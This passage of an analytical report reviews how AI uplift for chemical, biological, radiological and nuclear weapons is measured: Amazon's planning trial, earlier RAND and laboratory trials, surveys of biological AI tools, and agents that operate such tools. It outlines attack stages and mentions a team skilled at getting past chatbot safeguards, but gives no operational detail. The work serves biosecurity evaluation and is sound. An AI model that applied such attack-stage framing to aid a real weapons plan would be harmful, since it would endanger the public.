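
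They also argue that including experts would have inflated the measured uplift. This is wrong for a study with a control group, since the experts' existing skill would raise both groups' scores and cancel out. Excluding experts also limits the results, which do not cover the mid-level actors whom Bajema and Zarka expected to gain most. Righetti estimates that science graduates account for most of the risk once AI can help them. Many of these graduates would have been over the limit.

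Each scenario specified the weapon and the target, so participants planned only the later stages. For chemical and biological weapons, these were acquisition, production, weaponisation, delivery, and a final stage combining personal safety with avoiding defences. Radiological weapons had no separate weaponisation stage. For nuclear weapons, the stages were acquiring material, transporting it, crossing a border and personal safety.

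The profile described the attacker's life and motives, and participants wrote their plans in the first person. Because the profile gave every participant a motive, the study measures only capability. It doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which was the largest source of uncertainty in Righetti's estimate without AI.

The baseline group had a search engine "instead" of the model, but the paper does not explain whether people with the model could search as well. If they could not, the measured gain is probably too low, because a real attacker could use both the model and a search engine.

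### A plan from scratch and an improved plan

Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups to measure two kinds of uplift from a chatbot. Generative uplift is the gain for someone who has no plan and asks the chatbot to draw one up, as a banknote forger might. Revisionist uplift is the gain for someone who already has a plan and asks the chatbot to find its gaps.

| Group | Day 1, six hours | Day 2, four hours | People |
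|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model | 178 |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | – | 178 |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | – | 175 |

Generative uplift is the difference between the treatment group's scores and the scores of all the plans written on the first day without the model. Revisionist uplift is the change in the crossover group's scores from the first day to the second.

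The revisionist comparison has a serious weakness, because no group revised its plans without the model. Most people could improve a plan with four more hours and a night to think about it, and the model's measured effect includes that improvement. Asking half of the control group to return and revise with a search engine would have separated the two effects.

Even so, there was good reason to measure both, because in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. The average ratings of the radiological plans also suggest a difference. Technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but gave revised plans only 17%, even though their writers had spent ten hours on them instead of six. People who already had a plan may have kept its bad choices. However, the groups were made up of different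 people, so some of the difference may be chance.

### When a gain counts as material

Two technical experts and two operational experts (specialists in terrorism, crime or security) graded each plan. If their scores were far apart, one or two more experts joined them. Technical experts rated accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and the chance of success as a percentage. Operational experts estimated the chances of avoiding arrest and of carrying out the non-scientific work. Both groups also judged whether the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause the intended harm.

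The graders assessed each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so a poor production stage did not lower the score for delivery. Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages requires this kind of conditional rating.

A gain counts as material if the same rating improves in both comparisons, generative and revisionist, and passes two tests in each:

- The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons.
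- It is at least 10% of the length of the scale, which means one point on the 11-point scale or ten percentage points for a likelihood.

The correction is necessary because each plan receives so many ratings. A chemical or biological plan receives five ratings for each of its five stages and four for the whole plan, which makes 29. If the model had no effect, testing every rating at the 5% level would still produce 29 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 29 tests each result would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.0017. That is stricter than the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about cause and effect.

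Here is how the rule would treat three invented results for banknote plans, all of them statistically significant:

| Rating | Gain from scratch | Gain on revision | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the design stage | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | Yes |
| Completeness of the printing stage | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | No, the second gain is too small |
| Chance of passing the notes | From 2% to 8% | From 2% to 7% | No, both gains are below ten percentage points |

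In the last row, the forger's chance roughly quadruples, but the increase is too small to meet the rule. The same thing could have happened in the biological domain. Technical experts gave biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon and about a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the chances without the model had been zero, neither increase would have reached the ten points the rule requires, though the ratings of individual stages could still have met it. For unlikely events, a rule based on the ratio of the chances with and without the model would be more sensitive.

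Requiring a gain in both comparisons makes false alarms less likely, and the two comparisons have different weaknesses. Extra time can explain only a gain on revision, while differences between the people in the groups can explain only a gain from scratch. However, a model that is very good at writing new plans but useless at improving old ones would not reach the threshold, even though the first ability alone could be dangerous.

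### Material uplift in one domain

The study added three checks to the main rule, all based only on plans made with the model. One was whether experts rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level. Another compared the average chances of success with the record of past plots, using the lower of the technical and operational ratings. The table shows both, with the thresholds for success in brackets.

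| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not rated |

The remaining check looked for technical instructions by searching for words such as "steps" and "gram". Between 96% and 98% of the conversations passed, but this means little because harmless text, such as a bread recipe, could also pass.

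The chemical result shows that expert-level answers do not necessarily produce uplift. Experts rated the model's chemical instruction about as highly as its radiological instruction, but people with a search engine produced chemical plans that were not materially worse than those of people with the model. A developer who tested only the quality of the answers would have put the two domains in the same category. The model improved the operational side of chemical plans only when people revised existing ones. That improvement came close to the threshold, but the extra four hours for revision may explain it.

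Gupta and colleagues do not explain why the radiological plans improved most, and they consider finding out a high priority. They report significant generative uplift in the technical ratings and place the domain "slightly above" the threshold, so the gain is confirmed but modest.

The comparison with past plots is less informative than it seems, because the thresholds are lowest where past attackers failed most often. In the database used to set them, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to a release but only 3 of 42 radiological plots did, so a chemical plan had to reach 55% and a radiological plan 7%. The radiological plans, at 23%, would have fallen short of the biological threshold. The comparison also ignores the plans made without the model, so a domain could meet its threshold with no uplift.

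Technical and operational experts also disagreed widely about the same plans. On average, technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. Using the lower figure is reasonable, because an attack fails if either its technical or its operational part fails. The higher figure would have put biology well above the casualty threshold.

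Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified, and updated the model's output filter. In a retest with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper reports this in a single sentence, without the number of participants or their scores. The original gain was only slightly above the threshold, so a small drop would have been enough to pass. Testing fewer participants could also have led to a pass, because any gain would have been less likely to reach statistical significance.

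### What one trial can confirm

In a controlled comparison, similar people do the same task and only one group has the model, so a difference in results larger than chance must come from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against generalising beyond the people, task, setting and AI system tested, since a single trial is evidence about only that combination.

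Amazon tested only one scenario in each domain, so its findings are narrow. The radiological finding covers one weapon, one attacker and one goal, and the biological result does not rule out misuse in other biological scenarios. The attacker in the nuclear scenario was a smuggler who wanted to obtain and move nuclear material, not build anything. He had ten times the budget of the other three attackers. This scenario is close to the theft that the Frontier Model Forum's experts considered one of the most severe nuclear outcomes, but it provides no evidence about weapon design. Any difference between the nuclear result and the others could come from the domain, the actor or the goal.

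A verdict of "no material uplift" does not rule out a real gain either. By a rough calculation, a comparison of about 45 people with the model and 90 without, corrected for 29 ratings, would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). If the standard deviation were two points, that would be a gain of 1.4 points, and the study would often miss a gain of one point, which counts as material under the study's own rule.

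The causal claim depends partly on how the researchers assigned people to groups. They call the study a randomised trial in an appendix, but describe the assignment only as an attempt to balance participants' experience with chatbots. In the radiological domain, 35 people wrote plans with the model from the start, compared with 42 and 43 in the other two groups, and the paper does not explain the difference. If weaker planners had dropped out of the smaller group, its average would have risen. The revisionist comparison does not involve this group, so the verdict does not depend on that group alone.

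Blind grading probably worked better than in many studies of this kind. Before the experts saw the plans, staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model, although a chatbot's writing style may still have been recognisable. The paper describes how disagreements were handled but does not report how closely the graders agreed overall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks for a statistic on grader agreement.

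Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports both 527 non-expert "red teams" and 527 "participants", but the group sizes add up to 531. The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78. This second discrepancy is probably because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people. If the same 11 served in both domains, there were 35 technical experts, which gives 67 with the 32 operational ones. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the verdicts.

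The study's most basic limit is that nobody carried out the plans, because doing so would be unethical. Its estimates of how likely the plans were to succeed are experts' opinions of written documents.

### Earlier and smaller planning trials

RAND, an American research organisation, had tried a similar comparison with the models of summer 2023. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 15 teams up to seven weeks, and each person up to 80 hours, to plan a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had a different kind of attacker. Twelve of the teams had three members with relevant research experience. In each scenario, one of these teams had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots.

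Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its two averages (the square root of their product), because a plan must be feasible in both respects. One team averaged 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was √(4.5 × 1.25) ≈ 2.4. An ordinary average would have been almost 2.9.

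Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance in 64% of such studies if chatbots had no effect. This figure comes from the 12 main teams. The other three teams had different skills. Two of them, with little knowledge of biology or chatbots, came last and third from last among the 15, while the other, skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards, came first. Its score seems to have come mainly from reading the scientific literature. It also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

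Mouton and colleagues had too little evidence for their firm conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the chatbots of the time. The published scores imply a 95% range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 is 10% of the scale, which is material under Amazon's later rule. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. The models are now three years old, so the study is mainly of historical interest as an early controlled test of a complete scenario.

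Later planning trials in biology have produced different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test by OpenAI with 100 participants that found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4. In a table of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial by Anthropic, with eight to ten people per group, in which the company's models raised scores by factors of 2.53 and 1.70. Amazon's larger study then found the least uplift in biology. The models, scenarios and scoring all differed, so each result could be correct for the use-case tested.

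The choice of baseline can change what a trial measures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used the company's new open model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. Nobody worked with a search engine alone, so the trial could show whether releasing Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already offered, but not whether either model was more useful than the internet. The report nevertheless concludes that neither gives novices material uplift.

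Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Amazon's tests compare ranks and average gains. This is a sound way to keep a single unusual plan from deciding the result, but an attack may need only one unusually successful person. A study would be more informative about that risk if it also reported how many participants passed a dangerous level.

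### Why a plan and laboratory work are different use-cases

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, participants did laboratory work instead of writing a plan. The 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff who did not know which group each participant was in tested what the participants had made.

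In the trial, 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance (p = 0.759). The trial's designers had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

| | RAND | Gupta and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 small teams, most with research experience | About 530 non-experts | 153 novices |
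| Models | Two from summer 2023 | One unreleased model | Several from mid-2025 |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each | Six or ten hours | Up to 156 hours each |
| Outcome | A written plan | A written plan | A laboratory result |
| Finding | No significant difference | Material uplift in one domain | No significant difference in completion |

The last two columns address different questions, so their results should not be treated as conflicting. A planner needs to find information, choose among options and put steps in order, and a chatbot can be used for all of these tasks through text. A person at the bench needs steady hands and has to notice when something looks wrong. The baseline also differs. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

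The studies also differ in the feedback participants received. A mistake in written instructions stays hidden until an expert reads them, but someone doing the task can see a bad result and try again. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, so their participants could recover from poor advice, while Amazon's could not. But good advice was not enough if Hong's participants could not carry it out.

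Each kind of test covers things the other leaves out. The plans in Amazon's study covered buying supplies, delivery and avoiding the police, which Hong and colleagues did not test. Participants in Hong's study worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

An analyst can combine the two kinds of result only by treating them as steps in a chain. If AI doubles an amateur's chance of writing a workable plan, it can double the chance of completing the whole chain even if it doesn't help with the lab work. As with Righetti's novices, the increase would be smaller if the people who needed AI to write a workable plan were less capable than those who didn't.

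Hong and colleagues' trial also provides a rare check on the kind of judgement planning studies depend on. Before it ended, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The prediction for the internet group was almost twice the actual rate, and the prediction for the AI group was about five times the actual rate. They expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the AI group did slightly worse. Amazon's graders judged finished plans instead, but they also had to estimate how well a novice would turn instructions into results, so their percentages may have the same bias. If the bias affects plans made with and without the model equally, the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

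Some of the laboratory evidence also concerns planning. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of the internet group, partly because the models frequently recommended the wrong items. People who used the models more were no more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and more experienced users may catch them. The results of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), leaned towards the AI group but were inconclusive, with only five people in each group.

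None of these studies followed the same people from a plan to its execution. A study could do this with a harmless project. Participants would write a plan with or without AI, order their own supplies and try to carry it out, while experts predicted from the plans alone who would succeed. The results would show how well a plan's grade predicts success in the lab, which would help analysts interpret existing planning studies.

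## Starting from the tool instead of the use: assessments of AI biological tools

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework leaves out specialised biological programs, and Amazon's trial tested only one language model. But a biologist who wants to alter a protein would usually choose a program made for that job. Academic groups and companies have released more than a thousand such AI tools, and an analyst who starts from attackers and their goals may not know that a particular tool exists. In a tool-first assessment, assessors instead start by surveying the existing tools, then rate what each can do and ask how people could misuse it.

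### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explained why these tools need separate attention. Large language models, which are trained mainly on ordinary text, let people at almost every skill level do more but hardly change the most that anyone can do. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data, increase the greatest harm that the most capable actors could cause but do little for people who cannot operate them.

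Sandbrink classifies systems by what they are trained on and what they produce, not by their technique. Language models that are trained on genetic sequences and generate new ones therefore count as design tools.

Measuring uplift requires different baselines for chatbots and design tools. A natural baseline for a chatbot is a novice with a search engine, while for a design tool it is a well-equipped laboratory that already uses the best conventional methods. A trial like Amazon's, which excluded experts, could not detect an increase in what experts can do.

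Sandbrink also observed that a few rich companies made the leading language models, while many groups developed design tools and published most of them openly. He suggested compulsory pre-release tests for language models. For design tools, whose risks he considered less well defined, he put more weight on monitoring and checks elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic genes.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* still used the distinction in April 2026, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* lists language models and design tools as separate threats. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that the specialised tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have received most of the attention.

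### Reviewing the literature before testing the tools

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, advised the UK government not to begin by testing biological tools one by one. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, propose that assessors first read the scientific literature and consult experts about what the tools can do.

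Their main reason is that the tools vary. A tester can put the same B3 prompts to any chatbot, but biological tools take different inputs, produce different outputs and need users with different training. For example, a test of whether a protein design program could produce something harmful would not work on a genome assembly program.

Testing only the riskiest tools would still require identifying them first. With general models, a government can concentrate on a few leading companies or on the models that took the most computing power to train. Neither rule works well for biological tools, because their developers are scattered across universities and industry and some of the best tools need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, a leading program for predicting the shape of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ calculations to train. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*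 (2026) found that tools built for one purpose still outperformed large biological models on specific tasks. Selecting tools by size could therefore miss the most capable ones.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that anyone understands the threats well enough to choose tools by risk. It is unclear which step of weapons development holds attackers back most, and the answer may differ for poor and rich groups. This is also a problem for scenario-based methods, because Walsh's advice to concentrate on AI that helps with the difficult steps is of limited use until analysts know which steps those are.

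Testing a tool can also create risks. To find out whether the tool can do something an attacker needs, testers may have to work out how to do it, and others could then learn how from the finished test. A literature review takes fewer resources and adds less to the information that is already public.

CLTR's approach still includes some testing. Assessors would review a wide range of tools and identify the most concerning types. If the literature and the experts left important questions unanswered, specialists would probe tools of those types directly. Their findings could then be used to design automated tests for later models.

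This plan is weak because it depends on what people have already published. The developers of a tool for vaccine research report how well it does at vaccine research, and assessors have to infer how well it would do at something harmful. Assessors also tend to examine a tool after its release. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues for evaluating tools before release, while safeguards can still make a difference, starting with capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm such as a pandemic.

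The two positions are less opposed than they seem. If a review of existing tools shows that one type is dangerous, a government could ask developers to test the next tool of that type before they release it. Getting developers to run those tests may be harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

### How the Global Risk Index narrowed 1,131 tools to 13

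CLTR and RAND Europe carried out a large survey of this kind. They published it in September 2025 as the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes its six steps:

| Step | What the assessors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define categories | Grouped tools by scientific purpose | 8 categories |
| Search | Searched the literature (890 tools), asked experts (196) and filled gaps (45) | 1,131 tools |
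| Shortlist | Kept tools that might be at the frontier, then chose a varied set | 367 tools, then 57 |
| Describe the landscape | Recorded when and where the tools appeared | 76 countries for the full list, 24 for the 57 |
| Assess each tool | Rated misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability | Separate ratings |
| Combine the ratings | Gave each tool a composite score | Three levels of concern |

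The categories describe legitimate work, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. The assessors considered misuse afterwards, when they rated the tools and mapped them to the stages of a risk chain.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

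These 13 tools make up 23% of the final set of 57, but that percentage can't be generalized to all biological AI tools, because the assessors chose the set from tools that might be at the frontier and wanted it to include a range of misuse-relevant capabilities. The 13 are about 1.1% of all 1,131 tools, which is a minimum because the other 1,074 have no score.

The International AI Safety Report states that 61.5% of the high-risk tools (eight of 13) were fully open source. This is partly a result of the scoring, since easy access helps put a tool in the high-risk group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* evidently describes the same survey, although it counts 1,107 tools instead of 1,131. It reports a more informative finding, that there was no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers were apparently not keeping the more dangerous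 tools under closer control.

A composite score also contains a hidden assumption about the actor. Suppose an assessor of counterfeiting tools rates two programs from 1 to 5. One designs almost perfect banknotes but is available only to national mints, so it gets 5 for capability and 1 for availability. The other designs mediocre notes but is easy to obtain, so it gets 2 and 4. Adding the ratings gives both programs a 6, while multiplying them puts the second program ahead, 8 to 5. That order makes sense for an amateur, but a hostile state might be able to steal or copy the better program, so no single ranking would be right for both actors.

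*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues) points out that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore cannot check its ratings. Naming the tools rated red would show attackers which ones to look for, but without disclosure, developers cannot correct mistaken ratings of their tools unless the assessors contact them privately.

The ratings will also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to replace them. It plans to search the web for new tools automatically, use a language model to sort them by their technical descriptions, and pass the most important ones to experts. Developers will also get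 a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools, but RAND does not intend the calculator as a safety certificate.

### Why two reports of 2025 reached different levels of concern

Two American reports on AI and biology from 2025 reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that AI biological tools could not model disease and transmission well enough for someone to design a virus with epidemic potential, or to modify an existing agent to give it that potential. Scientists did not understand the underlying biology well enough, and there were too few good data to train on. By contrast, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

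The two reports could both be right, because they assessed different AI systems and different uses. The National Academies studied specialised tools and focused mainly on whether they could help create something new. Brent and McKelvey studied general models such as chatbots, and asked whether these could guide people through technical work that others had already done. A shortage of biological data limits the design of a new agent, but it does little to stop a chatbot from explaining established methods. In Sandbrink's terms, the National Academies found that the ceiling had not yet risen very far, while Brent and McKelvey argued that access had widened.

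The National Academies' conclusion about design had held up reasonably well by 2026. NTI reported that experts saw the months before its spring survey as a period of refinement, and that biological models still had difficulty with cases unlike their training data. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in the laboratory, though such a review would miss secret work.

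The National Academies also planned for their conclusion to change. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026), the National Academies' report defines uplift as what AI adds across a repeating cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. It then proposes "if–then" monitoring, in which observers watch for specified signs that a capability is emerging. A large new dataset of the right kind would be an obvious sign, since lack of data is one of the current limits.

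### Agents that operate biological tools

The distinction between general models and specialised tools becomes less useful when a general model can operate the tools itself. Batalis warned of this in 2023, and Sandbrink expected that combining the two could raise the ceiling of harm and make the new capabilities widely accessible. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum issue brief of 31 July, examines how general models might operate these tools.

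A person who wants to use an advanced biological tool usually has to choose the right one, prepare the input, write some code and interpret the output. Larger projects require several tools, with the results of one feeding into the next. An AI agent may be able to do much of this for the user. That would give more people access to what the tools can already do, which matters even if the agent doesn't advance biology.

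An invented example from counterfeiting shows why separate assessments can miss the effect. There are 1,000 amateurs, 50 small groups and five criminal rings. The table gives the quality of the notes each can make, from 0 to 10, and shops accept notes of quality 7 or above.

| AI available | Amateur | Small group | Criminal ring | Actors whose notes pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
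| Chatbot | 4 | 7 | 8 | 55 |
| Design program | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Agent that operates the design program | 7 | 9 | 10 | 1,055 |

The chatbot alone adds 50 successful counterfeiters. The design program alone improves the rings' notes but adds no successful counterfeiters, because only the rings can operate it. An analyst who added the two effects would expect 55 in total, but the two tools together produce 1,055.

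The Forum's brief describes several use-cases of this combined kind. A non-expert could have an agent run tools that previously required training. A skilled group could use an agent to coordinate a complicated project with less effort and less chance of detection. An agent might also build a new tool for a narrow task, or approximate a restricted one. A survey of existing tools could not include a program that an agent writes on request. The brief also considers agents that carry out parts of the work with little human involvement, which would make it harder to identify the actor in the use-case.

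The evidence for these combinations is still limited. The Forum's brief relies largely on conversations with experts and presents many of its risks as possibilities. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), RAND tested the first stages directly, including whether models could choose suitable tools for particular tasks. According to the Forum, agents could already do some of the initial work of selecting and operating tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two peaceful examples. Junior researchers successfully edited genes using an agent system, and Claude, a general model, designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. None of this evidence shows that a novice could complete a harmful project.

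The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test agents and biological tools together, but developers cannot test every combination. The 57 tools in the Global Risk Index form 1,596 pairs, and the full list of 1,131 tools forms 639,015. A specific goal or a difficult stage in a threat chain gives developers a reason to test one pair over another.

Zakaria had recognised the problem six months before the brief. In her presentation of the index, she warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between types of tool, and that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to a general model. A tool with a reassuring rating in 2025 may therefore need a new rating even if its code has not changed.

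### What each starting point finds

Surveying tools is a good way to find capabilities that nobody had associated with harm. Suppose art restorers use a program to match the colours of old inks. Someone listing ways to forge banknotes might never think of it, but an assessor who surveyed all colour software would find it and could ask whether forgers might want it. A survey also gives governments practical information that a scenario lacks, such as how many tools of a type exist, which countries they come from and how easy they are to obtain.

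But the same assessor would learn nothing about passing forged notes to shops, because nobody needs special software for that. A survey limited to biological tools similarly leaves out the general chatbots that might help someone buy supplies, plan an operation or avoid the police, although Righetti's calculation and the B3 benchmark both cover such tasks.

Tool ratings may also exaggerate the danger. *Virologist Opinions* cautions against measuring risk only by a tool's theoretical potential for misuse. A tool might rate highly for capability even if the few people able to use it could get the same result by conventional means, or if no attacker would want the result. Assessors could find the first problem by comparing the tool with the baseline, and the second by asking Bajema and Zarka's question about why anyone would use AI. Zakaria's list of qualities for the index includes neither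 a baseline nor an actor's goal, but her recommendations for future assessments include threat modelling, which would require assessors to say who might use a tool and what for.

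## What the cases show about the method's strengths and weaknesses

The six assessments start from different places and rely on different people's judgement, and most of them stop short of a test.

| Assessment | Starting point | Domains | Actors | Source of judgement | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | Kinds of help from a language model | CBRN in general | Unspecified | The author | Five rated roles for AI | None |
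| Bajema and Zarka | Weapon types and stages | Nuclear, biological, chemical | States and non-state groups, not separated in the tables | Survey, interviews, workshop | A grid of 30 cells | None |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Tasks in an attack | Biological (bacteria) | All skill levels, not separated in the results | Specialists and expert raters | 1,010 prompts and a grade | One model's answers |
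| Righetti | One scenario | Biological (epidemics) | One to five people acting alone | Past cases, surveys, reviewers | Yearly probability and expected deaths | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | One fixed scenario per domain | All four | Non-experts | Blind expert grading | A verdict for each domain | Written plans |
| Global Risk Index | Existing AI tools | Biological | Unspecified | Literature and assessors' ratings | 57 rated tools | None |

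Nobody tested the two broadest lists, Stewart's and the grid, probably in part because of cost. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part in a test of four scenarios. More than 2,000 registered and about 530 took part, or roughly 130 per scenario. At that rate, testing the 33 plausible banknote cases would require more than 4,000 participants. Expert graders add to the cost, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade plans first and experts could check the results. Even then, testers would have to choose a few cases, which they could do from a broad list.

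### Claims that a test can contradict

The claim that "AI helps people make weapons" is too vague to test. Gupta and colleagues specified the actor, the baseline, the stages and the size of gain that would matter. This made it possible for their study to reach a negative result, which it did in three domains. Stewart had named kinds of help two years earlier but, as Gupta and colleagues point out, did not run a trial with people.

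*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early classroom exercise, run in 2023, in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that chatbots would make very dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone as a baseline, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. RAND's later trial included that comparison. If the organisers of the classroom exercise had written out a full use-case first, they would have noticed that the baseline was missing.

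A use-case also shows where a safeguard could take effect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pivotal event in each scenario, a point where someone could have prevented the loss by acting differently. For the banknote forger, this might be when a cashier accepts the note. A scenario with no such point may still be a fair warning, but it does not help anyone decide what to do.

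### The domain missing from the grid

Bajema and Zarka's 2025 grid had no radiological category, yet the 2026 trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap, with a section on biological and chemical risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones. According to Carpenter and colleagues, a US terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radiological attack. A failure to imagine such an attack therefore does not explain the gap.

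The trial shows that the omission mattered in at least one case. Someone who used the grid to decide what to test would not have tested the radiological scenario, however carefully the experts had filled in the other cells. The trial included it because the researchers worked through all four letters of CBRN. A mechanical rule like this can find scenarios that a selection by experts leaves out.

The trial did not test the entries in the grid, so the result does not prove them wrong. The result also does not prove that radiological weapons are the greatest danger, because uplift is only one factor in the expected harm and the trial covered a single scenario in each domain.

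This one outcome is also a poor basis for judging the grid. If the trial had found uplift only in the chemical domain, the missing category would have looked harmless, although the reasons for leaving it out would have been the same. A better safeguard is to compare a draft list with an independent classification and record a reason for each category the list omits. Readers can then dispute those reasons without waiting for a trial.

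### When to stop adding cases

A list of use-cases has no natural end, because an analyst can always think of another actor, tool or goal. Carpenter and colleagues treat this as an economic problem, in which another round of scenario writing is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The benefit includes better estimates of risk and new ideas for safeguards.

Suppose a workshop costs €10,000 and each new banknote case is worth about €3,000 to the central bank. Another workshop is then worth the money if the bank expects it to produce at least four new cases. The first two workshops produce twelve and seven new cases, so the bank holds a third. The third produces three, so the bank stops. The bank can start again when a new kind of AI tool appears.

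Nobody knows the value of a case before they have thought of it. One unexpected case could be worth more than all the others together, and a falling number of new cases may only mean that the participants have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the value of continuing depends heavily on expectations about events nobody has yet imagined. Their stopping rule is still better than stopping when the budget runs out, because it requires the analyst to state those expectations.

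Combinations also multiply quickly. Righetti's scheme has 400 for biology alone, and the tools in the Global Risk Index form hundreds of thousands of pairs. Software testers face the same problem, and one of their solutions is pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the original banknote list, 20 well-chosen combinations out of 60 can cover every pairing of actor with stage, actor with role and stage with role. Twenty could still be enough if the analyst also distinguished free chatbots from paid ones.

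The shorter list can miss an effect that depends on three factors at once, such as help that is useful only when an amateur gets it from an agent at the printing stage. It is therefore better as a first sample than as a final list. An analyst who finds a worrying case among the 20 can then examine similar cases in the full set.

### Estimating how much a list has missed

Capture-recapture could help an analyst estimate what share of possible misuses a set of use cases covers. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

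As an illustration, two teams list use-cases for the same domain without consulting each other. One lists 20, the other lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 20 cases. If it finds cases in general at the same rate, its 25 are half of all the cases that exist, so the total is about

20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50

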